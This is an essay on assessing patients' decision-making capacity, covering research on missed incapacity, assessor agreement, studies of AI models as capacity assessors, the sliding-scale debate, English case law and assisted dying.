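Patients whose consent nobody questions may understand much less than the description of the four abilities suggests. For *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026) interviewed 56 patients from two German university hospitals by telephone. Most had lung cancer, and the rest had cancer of the oesophagus or liver. Their doctors had explained the treatment and the patients had consented to it, but it had not yet begun.

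The patients scored an average of 3.33 out of 6 for understanding on the MacCAT-T. Someone who gave a half-right answer to each of the three questions would have scored 3. Individual scores ranged from 0 to 6. According to the interviewers' notes, many patients did not know what stage their cancer had reached or whether it was curable. Hardly any mentioned that they could have chosen treatment for their symptoms alone.

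An earlier group of psychiatric patients did better. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013) reproduces results from 40 people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, 68% of whom scored above 4 for understanding. The two groups had to understand different information, so the comparison does not show that people with schizophrenia understand medical advice better. But doctors are much more likely to question the capacity of someone with schizophrenia than that of someone with lung cancer.

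The cancer patients scored well for appreciation, averaging 3.46 out of 4. But a patient can get full marks while wrongly expecting chemotherapy to cure her, as long as she accepts that she has cancer and that the treatment might help.

None of this shows that the patients lacked capacity. A patient who is able to understand her prognosis may still score low because her doctor explained it badly or she preferred not to dwell on it. Distress does not seem to explain the low scores. More than half of the patients who completed a questionnaire had notable symptoms of anxiety or depression, but the researchers found no significant link between these symptoms and MacCAT-T scores. The sample was small, and the most distressed patients may have declined to take part. Still, Sommerlatte and colleagues point to similar results in an earlier study of terminally ill cancer patients, who averaged 3.49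 for understanding.

The hospitals had already accepted these patients' consent. An English judge applying the test from JB's case, which requires a "broad, general understanding" of the treatment, might hesitate to find that a patient had capacity if she did not know whether the treatment could cure her. In everyday practice no one asks patients whether they understand this, and the threshold they have to meet is lower than the one in the textbooks.

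### How much incapacity do clinicians miss?

In a review by Sessums and colleagues, clinicians recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity. The reviewed studies compared clinicians' opinions with a forensic or expert psychiatric evaluation, according to the New England Journal of Medicine's summary. When clinicians concluded that a patient lacked capacity, they were usually right. They were 7.9 times as likely to reach that conclusion about a patient who lacked capacity as about one who had it.

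By these figures, 26 of 100 typical medical inpatients lack capacity, and clinicians notice 11 of them. The other 15 go on making their own decisions without the capacity to do so. Clinicians also wrongly judge about four of the 74 patients who have capacity to lack it. So they overlook incapacity nearly four times as often as they wrongly find it. But those four make up about a quarter of the patients judged incapable, which is a large share if that judgment takes away a patient's final say.

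Clinicians mostly miss incapacity in patients who can hold a conversation. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* describes a general medical ward where 52 patients, or 27% of the sample, lacked capacity within three days of admission. Thirty-eight were unconscious or so severely impaired that their incapacity was obvious. It took a psychiatrist to identify the other 14. In the 2004 study of 302 patients, about 50 could take part in an interview but lacked capacity, and the staff treating them had recognised only 12.

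England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* may not have done much to stop staff underestimating incapacity. In *Overestimating patients capacity*, senior nurses surveyed after the Act judged that 21% of medical patients, 20% of psychiatric patients and 6% of surgical patients lacked capacity. The paper treats these low figures as evidence that staff were still underestimating incapacity. But it compares the nurses' opinions with rates that other researchers had measured in other patients, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the patient groups.

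Barstow and colleagues say it is unclear whether doctors fail to recognise incapacity or are reluctant to diagnose it. Both are plausible. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, a 2026 project to train junior doctors, cites research in which doctors named lack of knowledge and of formal teaching as their main obstacles. Many doctors also equate incapacity with cognitive impairment, so they overlook patients who have a sharp memory but cannot believe they are ill. Doctors may be reluctant because a finding of incapacity means more work, a search for a surrogate and possibly a dispute. Incapacity can also go unnoticed because doctors presume capacity until they have reason to doubt it, and a patient who chats pleasantly and agrees to everything gives them no such reason.

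MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*, cite evidence that doctors more often request formal capacity evaluations for patients from minorities. They suggest poor communication may be part of the reason. Doctors tend to overestimate how well patients, especially Black patients, understand medical language, and may then mistake confusion about an explanation for an inability to decide. Marcó-García and colleagues found two studies in which Black psychiatric inpatients were less likely than White inpatients to have capacity. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for diagnosis, substance misuse and self-harm.

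### Do assessors agree with one another?

Experienced doctors can watch the same interview and disagree about whether the patient has capacity. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, Marson and colleagues (1997) recorded standardised interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Five doctors experienced in assessing dementia patients watched the recordings without knowing anyone's diagnosis. Their agreement was 98% for the healthy people but only 56% for the patients.

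A percentage like this can flatter assessors, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two doctors assess the same 50 patients, with these results:

| | Dr Brown: has capacity | Dr Brown: lacks capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Dr Adams: has capacity** | 36 | 4 |
| **Dr Adams: lacks capacity** | 4 | 6 |

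The doctors agree about 42 patients, or 84%, which sounds impressive. But each of them found that 80% of the patients had capacity. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, both would have said "has capacity" about 32 patients (80% of 80% of 50) and "lacks capacity" about two (20% of 20% of 50). They would have agreed about 34 patients by luck. The most they could have improved on luck was by 16 patients, and they managed eight, so kappa is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5. As a formula,

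κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the patients with Alzheimer's disease, Marson's five doctors had a kappa of 0.14, which was statistically indistinguishable from 0.

Assessors agree much more often when they use structured tools. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai, Owen and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 37 papers, and Bilanakis and colleagues quote its median kappa as 0.81 when assessors used an instrument. At that level, Dr Adams and Dr Brown would agree on about 47 of their 50 patients. Marcó-García and colleagues later found ten more studies that reported reliability. Seven of them used the MacCAT-T, and their agreement statistics were all 0.80 or higher.

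In the Greek study, three consultant psychiatrists each interviewed 13 of 39 inpatients with the MacCAT-T, then scored recordings of the other 26. Their scores for the four abilities were almost identical, with coefficients between 0.96 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. But all three scored the same interview with each patient. Their scores might have differed more if each had interviewed every patient separately, because they could have explained the treatment differently or seen the patient on a better day. The coefficients also don't measure agreement on capacity itself, since two psychiatrists who both give a patient 2 out of 4 for appreciation can still disagree about whether that is enough.

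Marson's doctors also had a standardised interview, but it did not help them. They lacked a shared rule for judging capacity from the answers. In a later study, he gave experienced doctors specific legal standards to apply, and they agreed in more than three quarters of the Alzheimer's cases, according to *Understanding competency standards*, a press release from the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Giving assessors specific standards seems to matter at least as much as giving them a standardised interview.

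The improvement from 0.14 to 0.81 should not be credited entirely to the tools. The patients in Okai's review had psychiatric disorders, and some were probably so ill that any assessor would have found them incapable. People with mild Alzheimer's disease are more often near the threshold, where a small difference of opinion changes the verdict. Doctors also disagree about other borderline patients. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, researchers sent one written case of anorexia to 223 doctors, and between 23% and 35% in each of three countries thought the patient lacked capacity.

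Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either, since assessors who share a prejudice will agree. No blood test or scan can show who was right, and MacIntyre and colleagues point out that without a gold standard, nobody can establish that a particular assessment was valid. Even the 42% recognition rate therefore compares clinicians' judgments with other judgments, although those came from specialists who had assessed the patients much more thoroughly.

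### AI systems as assessors

Human assessors miss many patients who lack capacity and disagree about borderline ones, so some psychiatrists have asked whether AI could help. MacIntyre and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI was not ready to replace doctors in assessing capacity but could soon screen patients and expose doctors' biases. They thought an AI tool would have to meet a lower standard for assessing capacity than for reading chest X-rays, because people find capacity so hard to judge. They also warned that a system trained on biased assessments would learn the bias.

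*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with medical boards at a Turkish hospital. Civil courts had sent 234 adults to the boards for advice on whether they needed a guardian. Each board had a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a specialist in forensic medicine. The researchers turned each file into a short written case that left out the board's conclusion. They gave the cases and the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and asked each model to choose one of five outcomes. The table shows how often each model agreed with the board. It omits the single case of guardianship for addiction or squandering money, in which all three models agreed with the board.

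| Board's recommendation | Cases | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship for mental illness or deficiency (Article 405) | 154 | 95.5% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, for old age, disability or serious illness (Article 408) | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
| Legal adviser, with limited restrictions (Article 429) | 18 | 77.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
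| No guardianship | 34 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| **All 234 cases** | 234 | 86.3% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| **Kappa** | | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

When the researchers repeated the whole exercise a month later, each model gave the same answer as before in at least 94% of cases.

The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the boards recommended Article 405 so often. A model that always chose it would have been right in 66% of cases, though its kappa would have been 0. The boards recommended Article 405 for 102 of 112 people with dementia and for 23 of 24 with moderate or severe intellectual disability. They recommended a legal adviser for nine of 12 people with mild intellectual disability, and no guardianship for 24 of 39 with no documented diagnosis. Choosing the most common recommendation for each of these four groups would have matched the board in 158 of 187 cases, or 84%.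 This rule is based on outcomes already known, and it leaves out 47 people with other conditions. Even so, the models could have achieved most of their agreement with the boards by using the diagnosis alone, which capacity assessors are not supposed to do.

In most of the errors, the models confused Articles 405 and 408, usually choosing 405 when the board had chosen 408. In real life, this mistake would replace guardianship the person had requested with guardianship imposed on them. Even a much better model would have had little chance of avoiding it, because Article 408 applies only if the person requests guardianship, and the vignettes did not mention whether anyone had. The hospital's records did not consistently include that information. Aydogan and colleagues think the models also gave too much weight to diagnosis and too little to the abilities a person still had. The study cannot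 separate the two explanations.

These results are weak evidence about how well AI could assess capacity at the bedside. Guardianship concerns a person's ability to manage their affairs in general, whereas a capacity assessor judges whether they can make one decision at one time. Specialists had also done the hardest part of the assessment before the models received the cases. In the sample vignette, a psychiatrist had already found impaired insight and judgment, and the woman had struggled to follow the interview. A bedside assessor has to discover these things by talking to the patient. She must notice that the patient cannot hear, explain the operation again in simpler words, and think of the question that reveals whether a refusal depends on a false belief. No one had asked Starson what he thought would happen if his condition got worse, so a written summary of his case could not have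 included his answer.

The boards' recommendations are expert opinions and don't settle whether a person has capacity. In Turkey, a judge makes the final decision. The researchers also did not check whether rewording the vignettes would change the models' answers.

Screening is a more modest use for AI and addresses missed incapacity more directly. Sandlin, Arze and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*, built a system to flag emergency patients aged 65 or over who might need a proper assessment. It combines vital signs, the urgency of the case and how the patient arrived with ChatGPT's reading of the main complaint. They developed it on the records of 51,195 patients at a Boston hospital and limited it to flagging at most 15% of patients. To test it, three clinicians reviewed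 2,000 of the records and judged whether each patient had probably had capacity. Given one patient all three thought incapable and one all three thought capable, the system would rate the first as higher risk about 85% of the time.

The test left out the hardest cases, the patients the reviewers were unsure about. The reviewers also relied on some of the same information as the system, such as vital signs, which would make the two agree more often. Nobody had assessed the patients' capacity in person. A chart may mention confusion or delirium if a doctor noticed it, but if nobody noticed a talkative patient's incapacity, the chart probably looks normal. The test therefore cannot show whether the system would find the patients whom clinicians miss.

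## Why might riskier decisions demand more ability?

A doctor who fails to notice that a patient lacks capacity may do no harm if the patient is accepting antibiotics for a sinus infection. The same oversight could kill a patient who is refusing surgery for a burst appendix. Many clinicians, judges and philosophers conclude that the second patient should need more ability than the first before others must respect the choice. Ethicists call this view the sliding scale, because the ability required rises and falls with the risk of the decision.

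In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 books and articles that took a side. Twenty-two supported a sliding scale, in which the threshold for capacity rises with risk. Twelve wanted riskier decisions to require stronger evidence of capacity but not more ability, and seven backed neither idea. Berens and Kim later defended the sliding scale themselves, but found that most of its defenders had relied on its intuitive appeal and practical convenience.

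### Drane's three standards

The bioethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale with three levels in 1984 and developed it in 1985. Agich (1997), in *Can the patient make treatment decisions?*, explains the levels for practising doctors:

| Standard | What the patient needs | Example of consent | Example of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Awareness of the condition, and a sign of acceptance or rejection | Antibiotics for a sinus infection | An experimental treatment with serious risks and little chance of success |
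| Ordinary | Understanding of the illness and of what treatment would involve, and a choice that reflects her own values | Long-term treatment for a chronic illness | An effective treatment that would be a burden to this patient |
| Reflective | Much deeper understanding, and weighty reasons of her own | A risky, innovative procedure | A highly effective treatment for an acute illness |

A patient with a sinus infection meets the simple standard by taking the prescription, and the doctor need not test whether she understood the explanation. A woman starting insulin for diabetes has to meet a higher standard, because the treatment will fail unless she knows what it is for and works with her doctor. Agich's example for the most demanding standard is a devout and articulate Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. He contrasts her with a confused patient who pulls away when a nurse tries to insert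 an intravenous line. Both resist treatment, but only the Witness has made a decision that could justify letting her die.

On this scale, the risk of a choice is how much the patient stands to lose by making it, compared with the alternative. A dangerous operation can therefore be the low-risk choice if she will die without it. So a patient may have enough ability to accept an operation but not to refuse it, an implication many critics find absurd.

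The lowest standard, which requires only that a patient express a choice, is the hardest to defend. Mellgard and Gligorov, in *Complexity, not Severity*, note that people with dementia can often still express a choice after losing much of their ability to understand, appreciate and reason. If a doctor accepts "do whatever you have to do" from such a patient, he is relying on his own view that the treatment is good for her. He may be right to treat her, but her agreement is not informed consent.

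### Every threshold is a compromise

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the best-known philosophical defence of the sliding scale. They argue that no fact about a patient's mind settles how much understanding or reasoning is enough. Raising the threshold protects more people but leaves fewer free to decide for themselves, so anyone who sets a threshold is trading welfare against self-determination, even if they use the same threshold for every decision.

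Some decisions affect a person's welfare far more than others. If a hospital used a single threshold, one high enough for refusing dialysis would prevent many people with mild dementia from choosing between two skin creams, while one low enough for the creams would let some of them refuse dialysis with hardly any idea of what would follow. In *Deciding for Others* (1986), Buchanan and Brock argued that a variable standard strikes "a better balance" between protecting patients' well-being and respecting their self-determination.

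This is a good argument against treating any particular threshold as a natural fact, but a weaker one for raising the threshold when the stakes are high, because self-determination can also matter more in those decisions. Being overruled about an amputation affects the rest of a person's life far more than being overruled about a skin cream. Berens and Kim found 14 publications that appealed to the balance between autonomy and welfare, but few of the sliding scale's defenders explained in detail how to strike it.

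In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert separate whether a patient is competent from whether doctors may overrule her. They argue that doctors may sometimes be justified in overruling a patient who is entirely competent to refuse. A doctor who took this view could admit that the patient was competent and defend overruling her, rather than raise the threshold for competence until she fell below it. That would be more candid, but it would also remove the protection that a finding of capacity now gives her.

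### Miss T and the gravity of a decision

England's Court of Appeal adopted the language of the sliding scale in *Re T* (1992). Miss T, aged about 20, was 34 weeks pregnant when she went into hospital with severe chest pain after a road accident. She had pneumonia, and doctors gave her pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith. After spending time alone with her mother, she told a nurse she did not want a blood transfusion, although nobody had suggested one.

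She repeated this before a Caesarean section that night. She asked whether doctors could use other fluids. One told her they could, though these carried oxygen less well, and reassured her that transfusions were rarely necessary. She signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. The baby was stillborn, and Miss T was soon on a ventilator and needed blood. Her father and her boyfriend went to court.

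The trial judge found that she had been capable of refusing but that her refusal did not cover an emergency in which she might die. The Court of Appeal agreed that the hospital could give her blood. Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, advised doctors facing such refusals to ask whether the patient had a capacity "commensurate with the gravity of the decision", writing that "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

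The outcome did not depend on that rule. Donaldson thought there was ample evidence that pain, illness and drugs had left Miss T unfit to decide, and that her mother's influence would have invalidated the refusal anyway. Her case still shows why the rule is attractive. A drowsy woman in labour may be able to answer simple questions sensibly and still be unfit to make a decision that could kill her. But no one had told Miss T that she could die without blood, so we can infer little from her reply about whether she could have made that decision if she had been told.

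Donaldson held in his judgment that a capable adult may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for no reason at all, even if she will die. The highest standard on Drane's scale requires weighty reasons, so a doctor who followed it strictly could reject a refusal that English law would protect.

### What each mistake costs

Defenders of the sliding scale often appeal to the seriousness of possible errors. An assessor might override a patient who has capacity or honour the choice of one who lacks it, and she rarely knows for certain whether a patient has capacity. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has capacity, given the assessor's evidence. Let *A* be the wrong of overriding a capable patient, and *H* the harm of honouring an incapable patient's choice.

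If the assessor honours the choice, she makes a mistake only if the patient lacks capacity, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*H*. If she overrides it, the expected cost is *pA*. Honouring the choice is better when

(1 − *p*)*H* < *pA*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*H* + *A*).

When the two mistakes are equally bad (*H* = *A*), the assessor should honour the choice if *p* is above 0.5. When honouring an incapable patient's choice is nine times as bad as overriding a capable patient's (*H* = 9*A*), *p* has to be above 0.9. A patient whom the assessor thinks 80% likely to have capacity would keep the final say in the first case and lose it in the second.

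Courts do not follow this formula. The English standard of proof, "more likely than not", amounts to a cut-off of 0.5 whatever the stakes, and the judge in JB's case kept to it even though JB's gangrene could have killed her. The American model law of 2023 favours the patient more, since it requires clear and convincing evidence of incapacity. A judge who took that to mean 75% confidence would override the patient only when *p* was below 0.25, in effect treating a wrongful override as three times as bad as wrongly honouring a choice.

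Under the formula, the cut-off rises only if *H* grows faster than *A*. If both grow tenfold, the cut-off stays the same. Sometimes *H* clearly does grow faster. Miss T's father and boyfriend were sure that she would rather accept blood than die, so honouring her refusal might have deprived her of decades of life that she wanted. But if she had been a committed Witness, the stakes would have been high on both sides, because a forced transfusion would have violated her deepest beliefs.

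A more basic problem is that *p* measures the assessor's confidence, not the patient's ability. If a patient only just passed a perfect test of capacity, *p* would be 1, and the assessor should honour her choice however large *H* is. The formula alone therefore supports demanding better evidence in risky cases, but not more ability from the patient.

To reach that conclusion, a defender of the sliding scale has to add Buchanan and Brock's premise that the threshold is itself a choice. People with less ability are more likely to choose something that defeats their own aims. We might accept a one-in-20 chance of this when someone is choosing a skin cream, but not when she is refusing life-saving treatment. If so, she needs more ability for the second decision, even if the assessor has measured her ability exactly.

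This reasoning could easily count against ordinary adults, who also make choices that defeat their own aims, sometimes with fatal results, but keep their authority. The German cancer patients whom Sommerlatte and colleagues interviewed scored, on average, little more than half the possible marks for understanding, though they had just consented to treatment for a life-threatening disease. A strict reflective standard might have disqualified many of them. Even for the riskiest decisions, therefore, the sliding scale should not demand more ability than most adults have, so the threshold cannot rise very far.

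### Fewer overrides in total?

Kim and Berens (2023) give the most ambitious defence in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*. They picture ability as a score from 0, for a patient in a coma, to 100, for perfect ability. Most patients are obviously competent or obviously incompetent, and the dispute concerns a zone of uncertainty between them. A fixed threshold cannot take account of risk, so they place it at the midpoint. A variable threshold is below the midpoint for low-risk decisions and above it for high-risk ones.

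Lowering the threshold for low-risk decisions reduces the number of capable people who lose authority, but increases the number of incapable people who keep it. Raising it for high-risk decisions has the opposite effects. Since low-risk decisions are much more common, Kim and Berens conclude that a fixed threshold would wrongly take authority away from more people overall than one that varies with risk. The table uses invented figures to show how this could happen among 1,000 decisions by borderline patients.

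| | Low-risk decisions (900) | High-risk decisions (100) | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: capable patients overridden | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Fixed threshold: incapable patients' choices honoured | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Variable threshold: capable patients overridden | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Variable threshold: incapable patients' choices honoured | 180 | 2 | 182 |

The variable threshold leads to more mistakes in total, 220 instead of 200. But it overrides far fewer capable people, and 180 of the 182 choices that assessors wrongly honour are low-stakes. This is an effective reply to the charge that the sliding scale is just a way for doctors to overrule more patients.

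The benefit of a variable threshold comes mostly from lowering it for low-risk decisions. If each wrongful override counts as 1 unit of harm, each wrongly honoured low-risk choice as 1/9, and each wrongly honoured high-risk choice as 9, the fixed threshold causes 200 units of harm and the variable threshold 76. But a forced amputation is much worse than a forced tablet, so wrongly overriding a high-risk choice might also count as 9. The variable threshold then causes 198 units of harm across the 100 high-risk decisions, compared with 180 for the fixed one, so raising the threshold does more harm than good. Lowering it for the 900 low-risk decisions still reduces the harm from 100 units to 38.

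Even that benefit may be smaller in practice, because doctors seldom question the capacity of a patient who is making a low-risk choice. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Berens and Kim quote, argues that if the threshold were the same for every decision, consistent doctors would have to examine everyone's competence, even without reason for doubt, which would be "paternalistic in the extreme". But doctors can presume capacity, as English law requires, under a fixed threshold too.

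Kim and Berens's comparison also depends on what counts as a mistake. If the threshold really is higher for a risky decision, a patient who falls below it lacks capacity for that decision, and an assessor who says so hasn't misjudged her. The tally of mistakes is easier to understand if each patient either has capacity or doesn't, and the assessor can only estimate which. Kim and Berens argue that a variable threshold best serves the epistemic goal of assessment, but the more their defence depends on uncertainty about the patient, the closer it comes to the rival view that only the evidence required should vary.

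### What clinicians already do

Many clinicians already use a sliding scale. According to Mellgard and Gligorov, a 2006 study by Scott Kim and colleagues found that assessors' disagreements about capacity depended on how risky each assessor thought the decision was. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study across three jurisdictions, several general-hospital psychiatrists said they raised the threshold itself for riskier decisions. A 2026 guide, *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, also accepts that a person may have the capacity to join a one-off interview study but not a randomised drug trial.

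One of the psychiatrists described a woman with anorexia who also had difficulty swallowing. Another assessor had found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, the psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The threshold appears to have fallen with the risk, but the two assessors might have disagreed anyway. And if the woman had been playing down the danger of choking, the therapist's finding meant that her beliefs were more accurate than they had seemed, so she might have met the same threshold.

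High-risk decisions may also seem to require more ability because many of them are complicated. Mellgard and Gligorov think complexity is the only good reason to move the threshold. A patient with appendicitis faces a simple choice because she will probably die if she refuses surgery. A patient choosing between two chemotherapies with similar side effects and limited benefits faces a much harder choice, even if refusing both would make little difference. The comparison is useful, but it does not refute the sliding scale. If one tablet occasionally causes a rash and another occasionally causes death, the two warnings are equally easy to understand, but many people would still want firmer assurance that the patient had understood the second.

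*Going home?*, a study of people with dementia leaving hospital, compared what staff said in interviews with what they did on the wards and found a more worrying pattern. Staff knew they were supposed to assess how a patient made the decision, but their fears about the outcome influenced their findings. They were likely to find that a patient who disagreed with the team lacked capacity, and they usually didn't assess patients who agreed. A liaison nurse suggested assessing everyone routinely, before anyone knew whether the patient would object.

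These studies show that a sliding scale is workable and familiar, but not that clinicians use it well. A doctor convinced that a refusal would be disastrous can keep raising the threshold until the patient fails, and may sincerely believe that he is assessing her abilities.

### Assisted dying

If the threshold should rise with the stakes, it should presumably be highest for a decision to end one's life. But the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which would have legalised assisted dying in England and Wales, relied on the ordinary test in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. An applicant also had to have six months or less to live and a clear, settled and informed wish to die, free from pressure. Two doctors would have assessed each request at least seven days apart (Nugent, 2026, *UK End of Life Bill*). A panel would then have reviewed the case, followed by a reflection period of normally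 14 days.

The House of Commons rejected the assisted dying bill on 11 September 2026 by 286 votes to 270, according to Pylas (2026), in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales*. Members had passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes in 2025, but opponents in the House of Lords prolonged the debate until time ran out. Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, then reintroduced it. Mullock (2026), in *Comment*, wrote in October that the debate was far from over, and the Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* argues that the subject deserves more than the procedure for bills from individual members.

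Supporters of the ordinary test can appeal to consistency. JB needed only a broad, general understanding of an amputation to be able to refuse it, even if she died as a result. It would be odd to require much greater ability from a dying woman who wants to avoid her last few weeks. Nugent, who supported the bill, bases his case on the autonomy of terminally ill people. When his wife Anne was dying of cancer, she made plans to end her life. He says her quality of life soared once the plans were in place, and she eventually died naturally. If he is right, wrongly turning away a capable person can spoil her last months as well as her death.

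Opponents can reply that refusing treatment is different from asking for help to die. A surgeon who operates despite a capable patient's refusal commits assault, which is a strong reason to keep the legal threshold for refusal low. Declining to supply lethal drugs is not assault, so Parliament could set a higher standard for assisted dying without permitting doctors to force treatment on people.

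The Act's other rules caused a separate dispute. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) explains that professionals would have had to take all practicable steps to help an applicant have capacity before finding that she lacked it. For most decisions this rule protects disabled people from exclusion, but in assisted dying it would have legally required professionals to help someone become able to decide to end her own life, and that help could turn into helping her decide to do it. The Royal College of Psychiatrists had also warned that the bill left too many questions unanswered about safeguards for people with mental illness.

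The error-cost formula does not settle which side is right. *H* seems enormous because death is irreversible, but an applicant who really has less than six months to live would lose much less time than Miss T might have lost. A capable applicant whom the doctors turn away may suffer until she dies. Both harms are uncertain, partly because nobody can reliably predict when a patient will die. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and MP, told the Commons that when he has to say whether a patient has six months to live, he is "as often wrong" as right.

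The opponents' concerns about capacity support thorough assessment more than they support requiring exceptional ability. In the review by Sessums and colleagues, clinicians recognised only 42% of patients who lacked capacity. If two doctors did no better and their mistakes were independent, both would miss incapacity in about 34% of such patients (0.58 × 0.58). The figure could be lower, because doctors assessing a request to die should do much better than doctors on a routine ward round, or higher, because two doctors may miss the same thing for the same reason. A higher threshold would exclude some of the patients they missed, but also some capable patients. It would not protect a fully capable woman whose relatives were pressing her to die, or whose doctors were wrong about how long she had left.

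## Can someone be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it?

On a sliding scale, the riskier a patient's choice is, the more decision-making ability the patient needs to have the capacity to make it. Refusing a treatment can be far riskier than accepting it. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, imagines a patient, Joe, whose doctors have found a cancer early. A straightforward and safe operation could save his life. If Joe accepts it, he takes little risk and needs only modest ability. If he refuses, he may die, so he needs much more. With the same abilities, he could therefore have the capacity to accept the operation but not to refuse it. Philosophers call this implication the asymmetry.

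John Harris, another philosopher, called the idea "palpable nonsense" in response to a court case about an adolescent. In many countries adolescents can consent to treatment but cannot always refuse it. Neil Manson defends that rule, arguing that adolescents share authority over their treatment with other people. Lawlor (2016) points out in *Cake or Death?* that this defence does not depend on capacity, so it does not conflict with Harris's claim. But Joe is an adult and shares his authority with nobody, so the only reason to discount his refusal would be that he is unable to decide.

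### The same facts for either answer

To decide about the operation, Joe has to know what will probably happen with it and without it. If he does not realise that the cancer could kill him, he is as unprepared to accept the operation as to refuse it, because he does not know what it is for. Manson makes this argument, as Charles Culver and Bernard Gert did before him. Mark Wicclair thought it odd that accepting a treatment should take much less ability than refusing it, when both involve comparing the same two outcomes.

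Some defenders of the sliding scale reply that accepting and refusing are separate decisions. Mellgard and Gligorov reject the risk-based sliding scale but think this reply can explain some asymmetries. In their example, a patient who refuses dialysis has to understand how she will die, whereas one who accepts it has to understand what life on dialysis is like. This is unconvincing, since a patient who knows about only one of these futures has not compared them. Mellgard and Gligorov also suggest that refusing may require a change of values. A woman with dementia who has always wanted to live as long as possible can accept dialysis by applying a value she already holds. To refuse it, she would have to revise that value, which she might be unable to do.

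That could produce a different asymmetry from the one the sliding scale predicts. If Joe has avoided surgeons all his life, refusing the operation is easy, while accepting it requires him to rethink his values. He might then have the capacity to refuse but not to accept, although refusing is much more dangerous.

Critics also suspect that the sliding scale is disguised paternalism. Doctors mostly recommend what they think is best for the patient, so the higher threshold applies mainly to patients who disagree with them. A promise never to overrule a capable patient protects her less if disagreeing can lead doctors to judge her incapable. In their systematic review, Berens and Kim found this complaint in eight publications. The legal scholar Elyn Saks asked who should define harm. Joe's surgeon may think that dying of a curable cancer is the worst possible outcome, while Joe may fear hospitals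 more.

Dan Brock answered that a doctor using the sliding scale must still assess the patient's abilities and cannot find her incompetent simply because he dislikes her choice. This protects a patient whose abilities are clearly high, but it does little for a patient near the threshold, who would have kept the right to decide if she had agreed with the doctor.

### The acrobat and the cake

The charge of incoherence is easier to answer than the charge of paternalism. Lawlor distinguishes how competent someone is from how competent he needs to be. When Joe refuses treatment, his ability stays the same but the threshold rises, so he can consistently be judged competent to accept the treatment but not to refuse it. Similarly, a child can be tall enough for one fairground ride and too short for another. But there is a reason why a faster ride needs taller passengers, and defenders of the sliding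 scale need to give a similar reason why refusing treatment requires more competence.

Ian Wilks imagined a moderately reliable acrobat who is as likely to fall with a safety net as without one. He thought it natural to call her competent to walk the tightrope only when the net is there. If he is right, competence can depend on risk as well as on skill.

But the acrobat is performing a feat, while Joe is making a decision. Schöne-Seifert (2017) argues in *Patients’ Decision-Making Competence* that Wilks has run several tasks together. Crossing without a serious risk of injury takes more skill when there is no net, and the acrobat is not up to it because she lacks that skill. A closer comparison would be her competence to *decide* whether to use a net. Whichever way she decides, she has to know how often she falls and what a fall would do to her.

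Lawlor therefore looked for an example with a single decision and two options. He took it from the comedian Eddie Izzard, who imagined the Church of England running an inquisition and offering its victims "cake or death". The question is very easy, but a mistake would be terrible. Lawlor thinks it makes sense to require little competence of someone who chooses cake and a great deal of someone who chooses death.

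In *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*, Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022) stood by their earlier attack on this approach. They had argued that the acrobat and cake examples beg the question, because both are persuasive only if competence already includes keeping oneself safe. The net makes the acrobat safer, but it does not obviously make her more competent. They also wanted a reason why risk should matter, beyond its seeming to matter in a few invented cases.

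Pugh thinks Lawlor could reply that competence at walking a tightrope includes not getting hurt, and ask why decisions should be different. Pugh answers that a person can make a dangerous decision perfectly well. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may die as a result of a choice that she fully understood and that reflected her deepest values. Her death would not show that she decided incompetently, whereas an acrobat's fatal fall does show that she failed at walking the tightrope.

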